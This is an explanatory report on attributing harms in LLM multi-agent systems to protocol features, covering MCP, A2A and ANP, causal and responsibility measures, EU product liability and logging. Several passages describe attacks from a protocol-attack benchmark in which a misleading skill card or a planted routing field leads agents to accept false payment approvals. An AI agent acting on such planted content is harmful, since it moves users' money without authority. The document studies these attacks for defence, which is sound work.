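# Attributing harms in deployed multi-agent systems to features of their protocols

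## Agents, protocols and why live experiments are often impossible

Attributing a harm in a multi-agent system means finding out whether it came from one of the AI programs involved, from the rules those programs used to communicate and divide their work, or from both together. The programs and the rules often have different owners, so who has to repair what depends on the answer. Investigators need other methods because they can seldom run the most direct test on a live system, which is to run it many times with one rule changed in half the runs and compare how often the harm follows.

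### Agents and the harms they produce together

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most agents today are built on a large language model, which is software that learns from a large amount of text and generates text in response. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, describe how such an agent works. It receives a task in words, writes a plan, calls a tool (such as a search engine or a payment system) by producing a short structured command, reads the result, and repeats the cycle. Because the model chooses each step, an agent can handle situations that no script anticipated. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that this flexibility often reduces reliability. They also warn that saying an agent "plans"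 means only that its output would count as planning if a person had produced it, and makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that communicate and affect one another's work. Sander and colleagues add that the agents share a common goal. This describes an office where a personnel agent handling a new employee must work with one agent that sets up computer access and another that sets up payroll. But it excludes markets, where the agents on either side of a trade pursue different goals and harms also arise. Reid and colleagues' main premise, that a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe when tested alone, holds in both settings. Because one agent's output is the next agent's input, a small mistake can spread and return to the agent that made it, where it looks like independent confirmation.

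Harm means damage to people or organisations, such as money sent to the wrong account, private records disclosed to a stranger, or a service that stops. Failure is broader because it includes faults that harm nobody. For example, a team of agents that writes a faulty program has failed even if a tester catches the fault before it does any damage. Research that counts failed runs can therefore be applied to harms only with some care.

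In computing, a protocol is usually a set of rules for the format, order and meaning of messages. Investigating a harm requires a broader definition, because agents can also influence each other without sending messages. In this report, a protocol is the set of rules and shared channels through which agents find each other, exchange messages, divide work and settle outcomes. A protocol feature is a design choice that someone could have made differently, such as a shared memory, the order in which agents speak, or a cap on prices.

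### Three layers of a protocol

Protocol features sit in message standards, in coordination rules, or in shared infrastructure that carries influence between agents although nobody designed it to.

Message standards fix what a message looks like and how a program must respond to it. They are older than language models. In the early 1990s, a language called KQML gave software agents message types such as "ask" and "tell". The AI company Anthropic developed one of the current standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data. A host application, such as a chat program or a code editor, contains a client that sends requests to servers. Each server offers some mix of data, prompt templates and functions for the model to call. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million downloads of the MCP development kits a month.

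Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents with each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects. An agent publishes a card, a file at a fixed web address that lists its skills and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card and sends a message. The first agent may then open a task, which has an identifier and passes through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed", and it returns the task's output as an artifact. The card matters because an agent that distributes work chooses a partner after reading its list of skills, which the partner wrote itself.

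The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is for agents that have never interacted and share no platform. In the opening exchange described in *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), agent A sends a signed request with its identifier, and agent B fetches the public document for that identifier, checks the signature against it, and issues a pass that expires after a time. The two can then negotiate how to communicate. Under the procedure in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), A describes its needs in ordinary language and proposes formats, and B accepts or makes a counter-proposal. Once they agree, each agent generates code for the new format and tests it with the other. This complicates attribution because, if an ambiguous negotiated format causes harm, the agents created that format, and the suspected feature of ANP is that it lets them negotiate one.

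One example of a feature in a message standard is how MCP handles sessions, which its maintainers changed in July 2026. Under the previous version, a server opened a session and issued a session identifier, which every later request carried in its header. The new version has no sessions. A server that has to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model a basket number, and the model includes that number in each later call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team consider this the better design because the model can see the number, reason about it and pass it on. However, a model that handles two baskets can send the wrong number. An investigator who reads only the log of that run will see the agent's mistake, but will find the design choice behind it only by asking why the model was given the number to handle.

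Coordination rules determine who may speak to whom, in what order, with what shared memory, and how work or goods are allocated. They are mostly set in the software that directs the agents, not in the message standards, so two systems can use A2A in the same way and coordinate differently. Suppose five agents review a loan application and the majority decides. Each reviewer might see the earlier verdicts before giving its own, or all five might submit blind. Letting reviewers see earlier verdicts is a protocol feature and a plausible cause of bad loans, because agents tend to reinforce each other's errors, which Reid and colleagues call conformity bias. The pattern of connections between agents is also a protocol feature. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that dense connections spread errors quickly while sparse ones make it harder for the group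 to correct them, which would mean that neither design is safe in itself. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so this is a hypothesis for investigators to test.

Shared infrastructure is easy to overlook because descriptions of how the agents communicate leave it out. Suppose agents on one platform use the same folder for temporary files. One agent leaves a draft there containing a customer's medical details, and another, searching the folder for something else, copies the details into a letter, although the two never exchange a message. Bisconti and colleagues list shared contexts, memory stores and tools among the routes by which restricted information can spread. They note that this can happen even when every model stays within its own access limits, because separate harmless outputs may together reveal the protected content. The feature in the example is the single folder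 open to all agents, and the alternative is a separate folder for each. If the platform keeps no record of which agent reads which file, the folder is also an unrecorded channel, a route of influence missing from the logs.

### One payment, described twice

A company uses a coordinator agent to prepare supplier payments and an operator agent to release them. Before a batch goes out, the coordinator must ask a payment service whether the batch is approved. It chooses among several services and, misled by a description that overstates what one of them can do, picks one with no authority to approve anything. That service replies that the batch is approved. The reply is correctly formatted and its signature is genuine, so the coordinator forwards it, the operator marks the batch as ready, and the payments go out. This example is adapted from *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026),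 a benchmark of attacks through agent protocols, which also describes a version where the operator checks the evidence for the approval and keeps the batch on hold.

That second ending is the best argument for calling the loss an agent's error, because an operator in the same position, with the same message, could have stopped the payment. On that view, the operator's developer should rewrite its instructions or switch to a more careful model.

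The loss is equally well described as a missing check. The protocol established who sent the reply but not whether the sender had the right to approve payments, so every operator on the platform has to check this itself each time. On this description, the platform should fix the problem at the hand-off by refusing any approval that arrives without proof of the sender's authority.

Both descriptions are true, since either repair would have kept the money in the account. A more careful operator protects one company until somebody replaces its model, and leaves the other operators on the platform as exposed as before. A check at the hand-off protects all of them, but it also delays some legitimate payments whose paperwork is incomplete. Investigators who stop once they find an agent that could have done better will never compare the two repairs, and with language models they can nearly always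 find such an agent.

Saying that a check was missing also requires saying who should have supplied it. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, the protocol cannot itself enforce its principles of consent and safety, which leaves enforcement to the people who build on it. Sander and colleagues found compliance checks and policy enforcement widely absent across the nine protocols they classified. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Akamai sees the July revision of MCP as moving still more security decisions from the protocol to server developers and platform operators. Akamai stands to gain from such worries, but its view fits the specification's wording. So when a standard lacks a check, its designers may have expected the platform to supply it. Whether the check's absence caused the loss depends on which alternative design one compares with the actual one,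 and that requires a stricter definition of cause.

### What stands in the way of a live experiment

A controlled experiment on the payment system would randomly assign batches to two versions of the platform, one with the check at the hand-off and one without, and compare their harm rates (the share of runs that end in a wrongful payment). Random assignment makes the comparison trustworthy because the check is then the only systematic difference between the groups.

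To learn how often harm occurs in the group without the check, the experimenters have to let it occur, to real suppliers and with real money, after an incident has already given them reason to expect it. A company might accept that if the harm is minor and reversible. Reid and colleagues, who write for organisations that control all the agents in their system, recommend testing in stages, starting with simulation and increasing exposure to real consequences only as evidence accumulates. That is good advice before deployment, but after a serious harm, few people would consent to being in the group without the check.

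The problem is worse when the harm is rare. Suppose that one run in 10,000 ends in a wrongful payment and that the check would halve the rate. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the experiment would need roughly 470,000 runs in each group, and about seventy wrongful payments would occur across the two groups. A system that handles a few hundred batches a day would need years to complete the experiment.

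The calculation also assumes that the runs do not affect each other, but in a multi-agent system they do. Suppose 100 false approvals are in circulation, half the operators have the check, and fifty false approvals reach each half. The operators with the check refuse theirs, so the coordinators send the same fifty to operators without it. The half with the check makes no wrongful payments and the other half makes 100, although each would have made fifty if no operator had the check. The group without the check therefore no longer shows what would happen in a system without the check, and the trial has prevented no wrongful payments overall. Statisticians call it interference when the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. The standard remedy is to randomise whole systems that have no contact with each other. A software firm with hundreds of separate customers may be able to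 do this, but a given market has no separate copies to randomise, and a memory that all the agents share cannot be present for only half of them.

The system also changes after an incident. Vendors update their models and withdraw old ones, so some months later nobody may be able to run the model involved. The protocols change too. Ghumare, who wrote a guide to A2A in 2025, reports that almost everything in that year's guides is now wrong in its details. A2A agents treat a client that doesn't state its version as a version 0.3 client, and agents that support only version 1.0 reject it. An old client reconnected to today's agents may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the incident. MCP's maintainers, however, have promised to keep a feature for at least twelve months after declaring it obsolete.

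A regulator, victim or academic cannot switch off a feature in somebody else's system, and may not even be able to observe it at work. A2A treats agents as opaque. An agent's partner receives its card, a task number and the states of the task, but learns nothing about its model, memory, tools or internal plan. ANP's design includes end-to-end encryption, so a company that forwards messages between two agents cannot read them. The system's operator has far better access, but is often also the party with the most to lose if the cause of the harm is found.

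Investigators therefore use logs, replays and simulations instead of live experiments. Logs, the system's records from the time of the incident, show which messages and actions came before the harm. A replay reruns the recorded incident from a chosen point, either unchanged or with one thing altered, without affecting real customers or accounts. A simulation runs a rebuilt or modelled version of the system with and without the protocol feature, as many times as the budget allows.

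## What it means for a protocol feature to cause a harm

The simplest test of cause is the but-for test that lawyers use, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. To apply it to a protocol feature, an investigator changes only that feature of the incident and works out whether the harm would still have happened. This is hard with language models because nobody can be certain what an agent would have written in reply to a different message. In one incident from 2011, however, the programs were so simple that an investigator can work out the answer with basic arithmetic.

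### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy an extra copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on genetics, on Amazon. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies for more than a million dollars. Eisen watched the prices rise every day and worked out why. According to the copy of his post in math-fun's *Algorithmic traders gone wild*, profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook raised its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the same two rules with rounded multipliers and reports a peak price of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

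The figures are consistent. Each daily cycle multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), citing CNN, reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April. Ten cycles before the peak, the more expensive copy would have cost about $2.2 million. At the same rate, an ordinary price of $135 would pass $23.7 million in only 51 days. None of the accounts mentions a buyer at that price, so strictly this was a failure and not a harm.

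Neither program malfunctioned. A seller who slightly undercuts a rival hopes to make the sale. Eisen guessed that the other seller, bordeebook, had no copy and planned to buy profnath's and resell it at a profit. (AskWoody's *Newsletter Archives* retells this guess with the two names swapped.) The two pricing rules together produced the runaway price, on a marketplace that let each program see the other's price and accepted any price either one sent.

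In this loop, prices grow whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. If profnath had priced its copy at 0.75 times bordeebook's, the product would have been about 0.95 and both prices would have fallen. If bordeebook had matched profnath's price, prices would have fallen by 0.17 per cent a day. If Amazon had refused any price above $1,000 for a book, the climb would have stopped there, whatever the programs did. So profnath's rule, bordeebook's rule and the lack of a cap (the protocol feature) all pass the but-for test, and none of the three parties can deny causing the climb by showing that the other two also caused it.

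But each of these answers holds only for the specific alternative considered. If profnath had priced at 0.99 times its rival's price, growth would have slowed from 26.8 to 25.8 per cent a day, too little to prevent the harm. If bordeebook had used a markup of 10 per cent, a $135 book would have reached about $16,000 in 51 days. A cap of $50 million would have made no difference by 18 April. The claim that the lack of a price cap caused the result is therefore incomplete without a contrast, which is the specific alternative, here a cap of a stated height.

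The outcome has to be defined just as precisely. Suppose Amazon had let each seller change a price only once a week. A book that started at $135 seven weeks before the 18 April peak would have cost about $700 on that date. The limit would have prevented a price of $23.7 million that day, but if nobody had stepped in, the price would still have reached that level later.

An investigator who already knows how an incident ended can nearly always make a feature appear to have caused the harm, or not, by choosing which alternative design to compare it with. The comparison is fairer if the investigator chooses the alternative before calculating, and chooses one that somebody could reasonably have adopted at the time. The comparison should also include the alternative's drawbacks. For example, a $1,000 price cap would also have kept rare books worth more than that off the site.

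AskWoody reports that on 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Somebody had corrected a price, but at least one of the two rules was still running. A week later bordeebook's price was $976.98.

### From harm rates to a single incident

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims about one event, such as that David's thirty years of smoking gave him cancer last year. Both kinds of claim can be made about protocol features. A platform's developers, deciding what to build next, want to know whether shared memory makes leaks more common, while a person whose records leaked wants to know whether shared memory caused that leak.

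Whether a feature causes harm on average and whether it caused a particular harm are separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't imply the answer to the other. Suppose that in every hundred loan decisions, letting reviewers see earlier verdicts turns five good decisions into bad ones and five bad decisions into good ones. The average effect is zero, but each of the five applicants it harmed would have had a good decision without it.

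The probability of necessity links harm rates to a single event. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the feature, given that the feature was present and the harm did occur. Under two assumptions it equals

(p1 − p0) / p1

where p1 is the harm rate with the feature and p0 the harm rate without it, both of which investigators estimate by replay or simulation. If p1 is 0.40 and p0 is 0.10, the probability of necessity is 0.75. Of 100 runs with the feature, forty end in harm. Ten would have ended in harm anyway, so the feature made the difference in the other thirty, and thirty out of forty is 0.75.

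The claim that ten runs would have ended in harm anyway depends on both assumptions. One is no confounding, meaning that runs with and without the feature don't differ in anything else that affects the harm. Suppose operators switch the feature on for their hardest work, and those runs would have had a harm rate of 0.30 even without it. The observed rates are still 0.40 with the feature and 0.10 without it, but the probability of necessity is now (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 0.25.

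Tian and Pearl correct for this by adding a fraction to the original figure. The numerator is the observed p0 minus the harm rate that all runs together would have if nobody used the feature. The denominator is the share of all runs that both used the feature and ended in harm. For example, if half the runs use the feature, the harm rate with the feature switched off everywhere would be 0.20, and the share of runs with both the feature and the harm is also 0.20, then the correction is (0.10 − 0.20) / 0.20, or −0.50. This lowers the original figure from 0.75 to 0.25. The harm rate with the feature switched off everywhere usually has to come from an experiment.

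The other assumption is that the feature never prevents the harm. This is implausible for many protocol features. For example, a reviewer who sees a colleague's verdict may copy a mistake or catch one. If the feature does sometimes prevent harm, the ten runs that would have gone wrong without it need not be among the forty that went wrong with it. In the extreme case, all ten are among the sixty that ended well, and none of the forty would have gone wrong without the feature. So if there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is at least 0.75 and could be as high as 1.

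When both assumptions fail, the probability of necessity could be anywhere between 0 and 1 given harm rates from an experiment alone or from observation alone. Combining the two can narrow that range considerably, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit. Mr A took a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who received the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 who did not, so the manufacturer argues that the drug barely raises the risk of death. The formula gives a probability of necessity of only 0.125 when applied to the trial. But among patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users died, against 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

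Half of these patients chose the drug, so the deaths among non-users amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients. The trial found that 14 per 1,000 of all patients would also die if none of them took the drug. The non-users account for all of those deaths, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. Apart from sampling error, the drug certainly killed Mr A. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but something similar could happen on a platform where operators choose whether to switch a feature on. If the operators most prone to harm avoid the feature, an experiment across the whole platform could show almost no effect, even though the feature caused every harm among those who used it.

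So far we have assumed that each run either would or would not have ended in harm without the feature. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, work out what follows when some of this randomness is irreducible. If no hidden factor affects the outcome, a run without the feature ends in harm with probability p0, whatever happened in the recorded run. The probability of necessity is then 1 − p0, which is 0.90 in the example rather than 0.75.

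With hidden factors, the answer is again a range. Watson and Beckers assume only that the feature never makes the outcome less likely under any hidden condition, which is weaker than assuming that it never prevents the outcome. In their medical example, patients who took a treatment recovered at a rate of 0.40 and would have recovered at a rate of 0.10 without it. Among those who recovered, the probability that the treatment was necessary lies between 0.75 and about 0.96. For agents built on language models, a figure like 0.75 is best read as a minimum, and anyone who quotes a single higher figure should say what they assumed about chance.

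### Redundancy, preemption and omission

The but-for test can fail when another cause would have produced the harm anyway. In redundancy, two causes are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose two services in the payment system each send a false approval, and either approval is enough to release the money. Removing one approval wouldn't stop the payment, so by the but-for test neither service caused the loss. In preemption, one cause produces the harm before another can. Suppose one operator releases a batch at nine o'clock, and a second operator with the same false approval would have released it at ten but finds it already paid. By the but-for test, the first operator didn't cause the payment, even though it released the batch.

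Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that deals with such cases, and Halpern's version of 2015 is simpler. The investigator first writes down a model, which is a list of variables and an equation for each that gives its value from the others. A set of facts is then an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the harm both occurred.
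2. There is some alternative to those facts under which the harm does not occur, if one may hold chosen other facts as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition on its own.

When nothing needs to be held fixed, this is the but-for test. In the preemption case, the second operator did not in fact release the batch. If we hold that fixed and remove the first operator's release, the money stays in the account, so the first operator's release is a cause. The false approval that the second operator held is not a cause, because the money leaves the account without it whichever actual facts we hold fixed. In the redundancy case, neither false approval is a cause alone, but the two together are, and each is part of a cause. Halpern remarks that people often mean such parts when they talk about causes in everyday speech.

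*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) interprets the second condition as a claim of necessity relative to chosen "contrast values". The condition requires only that some alternative would have avoided the harm, even an unrealistic one, so investigators still have to defend their choice of alternative.

Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on the model. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. If the model includes only the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are each part of a cause. If it also records whether the fire started from the lightning, the match or both, each is a cause by itself. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, counts this as a strength because the dispute becomes about which model better describes the world, which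 lawyers already argue about.

For protocol features, the choice of variables matters more than any detail of the definition of causation. Halpern points out that if a model of a patient's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking was a cause. Similarly, if the variables in a trace analysis are all messages and agents, the analysis can't identify a shared memory or a missing cap as a cause, however strong the evidence. The investigator has to add the feature as a variable, with at least one alternative value, and say how the agents would have behaved under that alternative.

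Halpern's definition also excludes feedback, where two variables each depend on the other, as the two sellers' prices did. The usual solution is to use a separate variable for each point in time. Tuesday's prices then depend on Monday's but not the reverse, so the loop becomes a long chain.

Omissions fit the definition, perhaps too easily. In the payment incident, the missing check on the sender's authority is a variable with the value "absent", and changing it to "present" would have stopped the transfer. But the same is true of every check that anyone might have added, including one at the bank. Halpern narrows the field by counting an alternative only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. This helps less than one would hope with protocols this young. Sander and colleagues found such checks widely absent, so a missing one is normal in the sense of usual, but not in the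 sense of what developers are expected to do under the specification. Investigators should say which meaning they are using, because the choice can determine whether the omission counts as a cause at all.

### Degrees of responsibility

This definition makes causation all or nothing, which is crude when a dozen agents took part. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade a cause by how many other things would have had to change before the outcome depended on it. If that number is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). When a candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that the measure roughly matches how people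 allocate responsibility.

In the earlier example of five loan reviewers who decide by majority, the first approves a bad loan. The other four see its verdict and follow it, although each would have refused the loan if it had voted blind. Each of the four has a degree of 1/3, because two other votes would have to change before its own became decisive. The first reviewer has a degree of 1, because the others would have refused if it had. But the rule that let them see its verdict also has a degree of 1, because under blind voting the loan would have been refused by four to one. An investigator who grades only the agents will find the first reviewer, think the explanation is complete, and miss that changing the rule would have been just as effective.

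Both degrees can be 1 because they are not shares of a total and need not add up to 1. Du and Chen (2026) repeat this point in *Audita*, a system that applies these definitions to signed records of agents' messages.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person knew. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is his expected responsibility given what he knew before firing. For a protocol's designer, the relevant knowledge may be what they ought to have known when choosing the feature. Neither number determines moral responsibility, which also depends on a person's intentions and the other options they had.

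### Dividing a harm between two features

Companies that have to share a bill want shares that add up to the total. A common way to calculate them is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. One adds the features one at a time, records how much each raises the harm rate, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the results for each feature.

Suppose a platform has two suspect features. Feature A is a memory that all agents share, and feature B is a rule that lets agents act on any approval without checking who sent it. In this invented example, 2% of runs end in harm with neither feature, 5% with A alone, 10% with B alone and 60% with both.

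| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| B first, then A | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.265 | 0.315 |

The averages add up to 0.58, the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.60. A's share is about 46 per cent and B's about 54.

Removing A lowers the harm rate from 0.60 to 0.10, a fall of 0.50, which is more than the 0.265 attributed to A. Removing B instead lowers it to 0.05, a fall of 0.55. Either repair alone prevents most of the harm, so a platform that uses the shares to choose repairs will underrate both. In runs with both features, and under the two assumptions behind the formula, the probability that A was necessary for a given harm is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.60, or about 0.83, not A's share of 46 per cent. For B the probability is about 0.92.

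The shares are similar because most of the harm comes from the combination. A alone adds 0.03 and B alone adds 0.08. The remaining 0.47 appears only when both are present, and Shapley's method gives half of it to each. No experiment could show that this equal split is correct, because it is a convention about fairness. The shares also depend on the list of features. If the investigator adds a third, such as a model that relies too readily on other agents' messages, the shares of A and B can change even though the system hasn't. A company may reasonably agree to pay 46 per cent of a bill on this basis, but the figure doesn't establish that it was 46 per cent at fault.

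### Proof of causation in European law

Courts have to rule on cause without such precise harm rates. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness if it more than doubled the risk. This threshold follows from the formula, which gives a probability of necessity of 0.5 when p1 is exactly twice p0. At any higher ratio, the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the illness. The rule is cautious because the true probability can exceed 0.5 at lower ratios, but it is reliable only when there is no confounding.

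The European Union instead relieves the claimant of part of the proof. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the revised Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Only natural persons can claim under it, so the company whose coordinator agent sent money to the wrong account could not. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property that isn't purely professional, and the loss of non-professional data.

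The definition of a product does not mention protocols, so a claimant would probably have to base the claim on the software that implements one. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effect on it of other products that people can be expected to connect to it, so a maker can't rely only on how its agent behaved alone. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later, so a claimant who shows that a safer protocol was available has identified an alternative for comparison but has not yet shown a defect.

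The claimant must generally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court presumes the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with such a defect. It must also presume the defect, the link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure of evidence. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a numerical probability. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a simulation in which the harm occurs as often without the feature as with it.

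The injured person doesn't need a Shapley division either. When several companies are liable for the same damage, that person can claim the whole amount from any of them, and a company's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law, and the companies would argue about shares at that stage.

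A claimant who has made the claim plausible can first ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, trade secrets are protected, and the court can require a form that a lay person can follow. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes the product defective. But the duty covers only relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a platform that never recorded which agent read which file in a shared folder has no such record to disclose.

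## What the records must contain

Somebody has to decide what to log before anyone knows which incident will matter. Developers mostly keep logs to find bugs, and a log that is good enough for debugging can still lack a link that an investigator needs.

In one example from Agent-Canary-Mas, a benchmark of protocol attacks by Liu and colleagues, a compliance agent must approve a $50,000 transfer before a payment agent releases it. A routing agent, whose role is only to advise, returns a document with a field that names a different address for the next step. The coordinator treats this suggestion as an instruction and sends its request there. An assessment comes back, and the payment's status changes from "pending review" to "approved". In the matching run without the misleading field, the transfer stays in manual review. The ordinary A2A logs contain the messages, the completed task and the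 final approval, but they don't connect the unauthorised address with the routing agent's document, so the transfer looks as if it went through in the usual way.

### What an investigator needs

A useful record contains the sender and content of each message, how the sender chose the recipient, and which candidates it passed over. Delivery needs a separate entry because the sender's log proves only that a message was sent, and the message can arrive late, twice, at the wrong address or not at all.

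It is harder to record whether an agent used a message than whether it received one. An agent can receive a false approval and ignore it. To find out whether the agent ignored the approval, an investigator needs the full input the model had when it wrote its answer, including any instructions and earlier messages the software added. The record should link that answer to the action that followed, with the arguments of the tool call, the result, and the change in the account or file.

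These records describe the agents. To attribute a harm to a protocol feature, the investigator also needs the protocol's version and settings at the time: which optional checks were on, how long an agent waited for a reply, who could read the shared memory, and what each agent's card contained that day, since its owner may have edited it later. If a platform switched on a check halfway through a month, a dated log of settings shows which runs came before the change and which came after, so the investigator can compare them. If a feature was on in every run, the investigator cannot make this comparison and will need replay or simulation instead.

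Runs that ended without harm matter as much as the harmful ones. Suppose 900 of a platform's 1,000 runs used a shared folder, and data leaked in 45 of those 900 and in 5 of the other 100. The leak rate was 5 per cent with or without the folder. If the platform had kept only the logs of the fifty leaks, the folder would seem to be a cause, because 45 of the fifty runs used it. If storing every run costs too much, a random sample of the harmless ones is enough to estimate both rates, provided the operator also records what fraction it kept.

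### Putting events in order

A cause has to come before its effect, but timestamps from different machines can show events in the wrong order because the machines' clocks disagree. If a coordinator's clock is 100 milliseconds behind and a reply takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, the combined log shows the reply arriving 50 milliseconds before it was sent.

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without trusting clocks. Event A happened before event B if A came earlier in the same program, if A was the sending of a message and B was its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to B. If no chain leads from either event to the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

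Programs can track this order with a later refinement, the vector clock. Each agent keeps a list with one counter per agent. It adds 1 to its own counter at every event and attaches the list to every message. When an agent receives a message, it first raises each of its counters to the value in the attached list if that is higher, then adds 1 to its own. One event happened before another exactly when the agent's list at the first event is no higher in any position, and lower in at least one, than the list at the second.

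Among three of the loan reviewers from the earlier example, A issues its verdict at (1, 0, 0) and sends it to B, which receives it at (1, 1, 0) and gives its own verdict at (1, 2, 0). C gives its verdict at (0, 0, 1). A's verdict therefore happened before B's, while C's is concurrent with both. If all three approved a bad loan, the rule that lets reviewers see earlier verdicts may explain B's vote, but C can't have copied its vote from a message. The order shows only that A could have influenced B, since B may have ignored A's verdict.

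This reasoning fails if the agents have an unrecorded channel. If C had read A's verdict in a shared folder, its list would still be (0, 0, 1), and the investigator would wrongly rule out copying. Logging each write to the folder as a sending and each read as a receipt prevents this error.

### What current tracing standards capture

Many tracing tools for agents build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which *A²E* (2026) describes as an operation with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. All spans in a run carry the same trace identifier, and links between parent and child spans show which operation led to which. A run of an agent system typically produces tens to a few hundred spans, according to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026).

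To keep the trace whole across machines, the sender has to put the identifiers in its message and the recipient has to copy them into its own records. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that does this when one agent hands work to another, with a span for sending, a span for receipt and a link between them. In the monitoring system in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), however, five agents each write their own log, so anyone following a request must join the logs afterwards. Even in a complete trace, a parent link records only that one operation started another, not whether the content of a message changed what the recipient did.

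OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to model calls, tool calls and agent invocations. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.41 also distinguishes calls to a remote agent from calls inside the same program. The conventions are still in development. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the event that stores a model's inputs and outputs opt-in. A company can therefore follow the standard and record the time and duration of every call but none of the content of the messages between agents. There are good reasons to leave this content out, such as customers' privacy, but without it nobody can establish what a receiving agent used.

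Vendors' own tools vary in what they record. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Agents SDK has tracing on by default and records model outputs, tool calls, safety checks and hand-offs between agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that logging methods generally keep inputs, results and timing, but are less consistent about keeping links between agents, the agents' stated reasoning, and the permissions behind an action. In the transfer case, the investigator needed the link and the permission.

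*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that OpenTelemetry spans do not record how fresh a memory is, although an out-of-date entry that an agent reads at step 3 may cause a failure at step 18. An investigator can't test whether an out-of-date entry caused a failure if no log shows when the entry was written or last checked. An expiry date on shared memories is a protocol feature that might prevent such failures.

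### From a local breach to a harm

Liu and colleagues built Agent-Canary-Mas to trace an influence from the message that introduces it to the task's outcome. It covers A2A, ANP and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), in which a central service registers agents and routes their messages. BCS comes from Ant Group, which also employs several of the researchers.

The benchmark has 975 pairs of tasks, 325 for each of three protocols, in health care, finance, logistics, research and travel. Both tasks in a pair share the same goal, facts, roles, tools and pool of agents. In the malicious task, a legitimate participant misuses one thing it is normally allowed to publish or send, such as its list of skills. The participant has no stolen passwords and cannot see other agents' private data. The researchers ran every pair with three models (MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra), which makes 5,850 runs.

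They divide the path of an attack into six stages. In the transfer case, the misleading address enters with the adviser's document (entry) and arrives at the coordinator (reach), which treats it as an instruction (consume). The request then goes to the wrong agent (propagate), the system accepts the assessment that comes back (decision), and the payment's status changes (effect). An attack can stop at any stage, for example when an agent asks for more evidence or writes a small script to check a suspicious reply.

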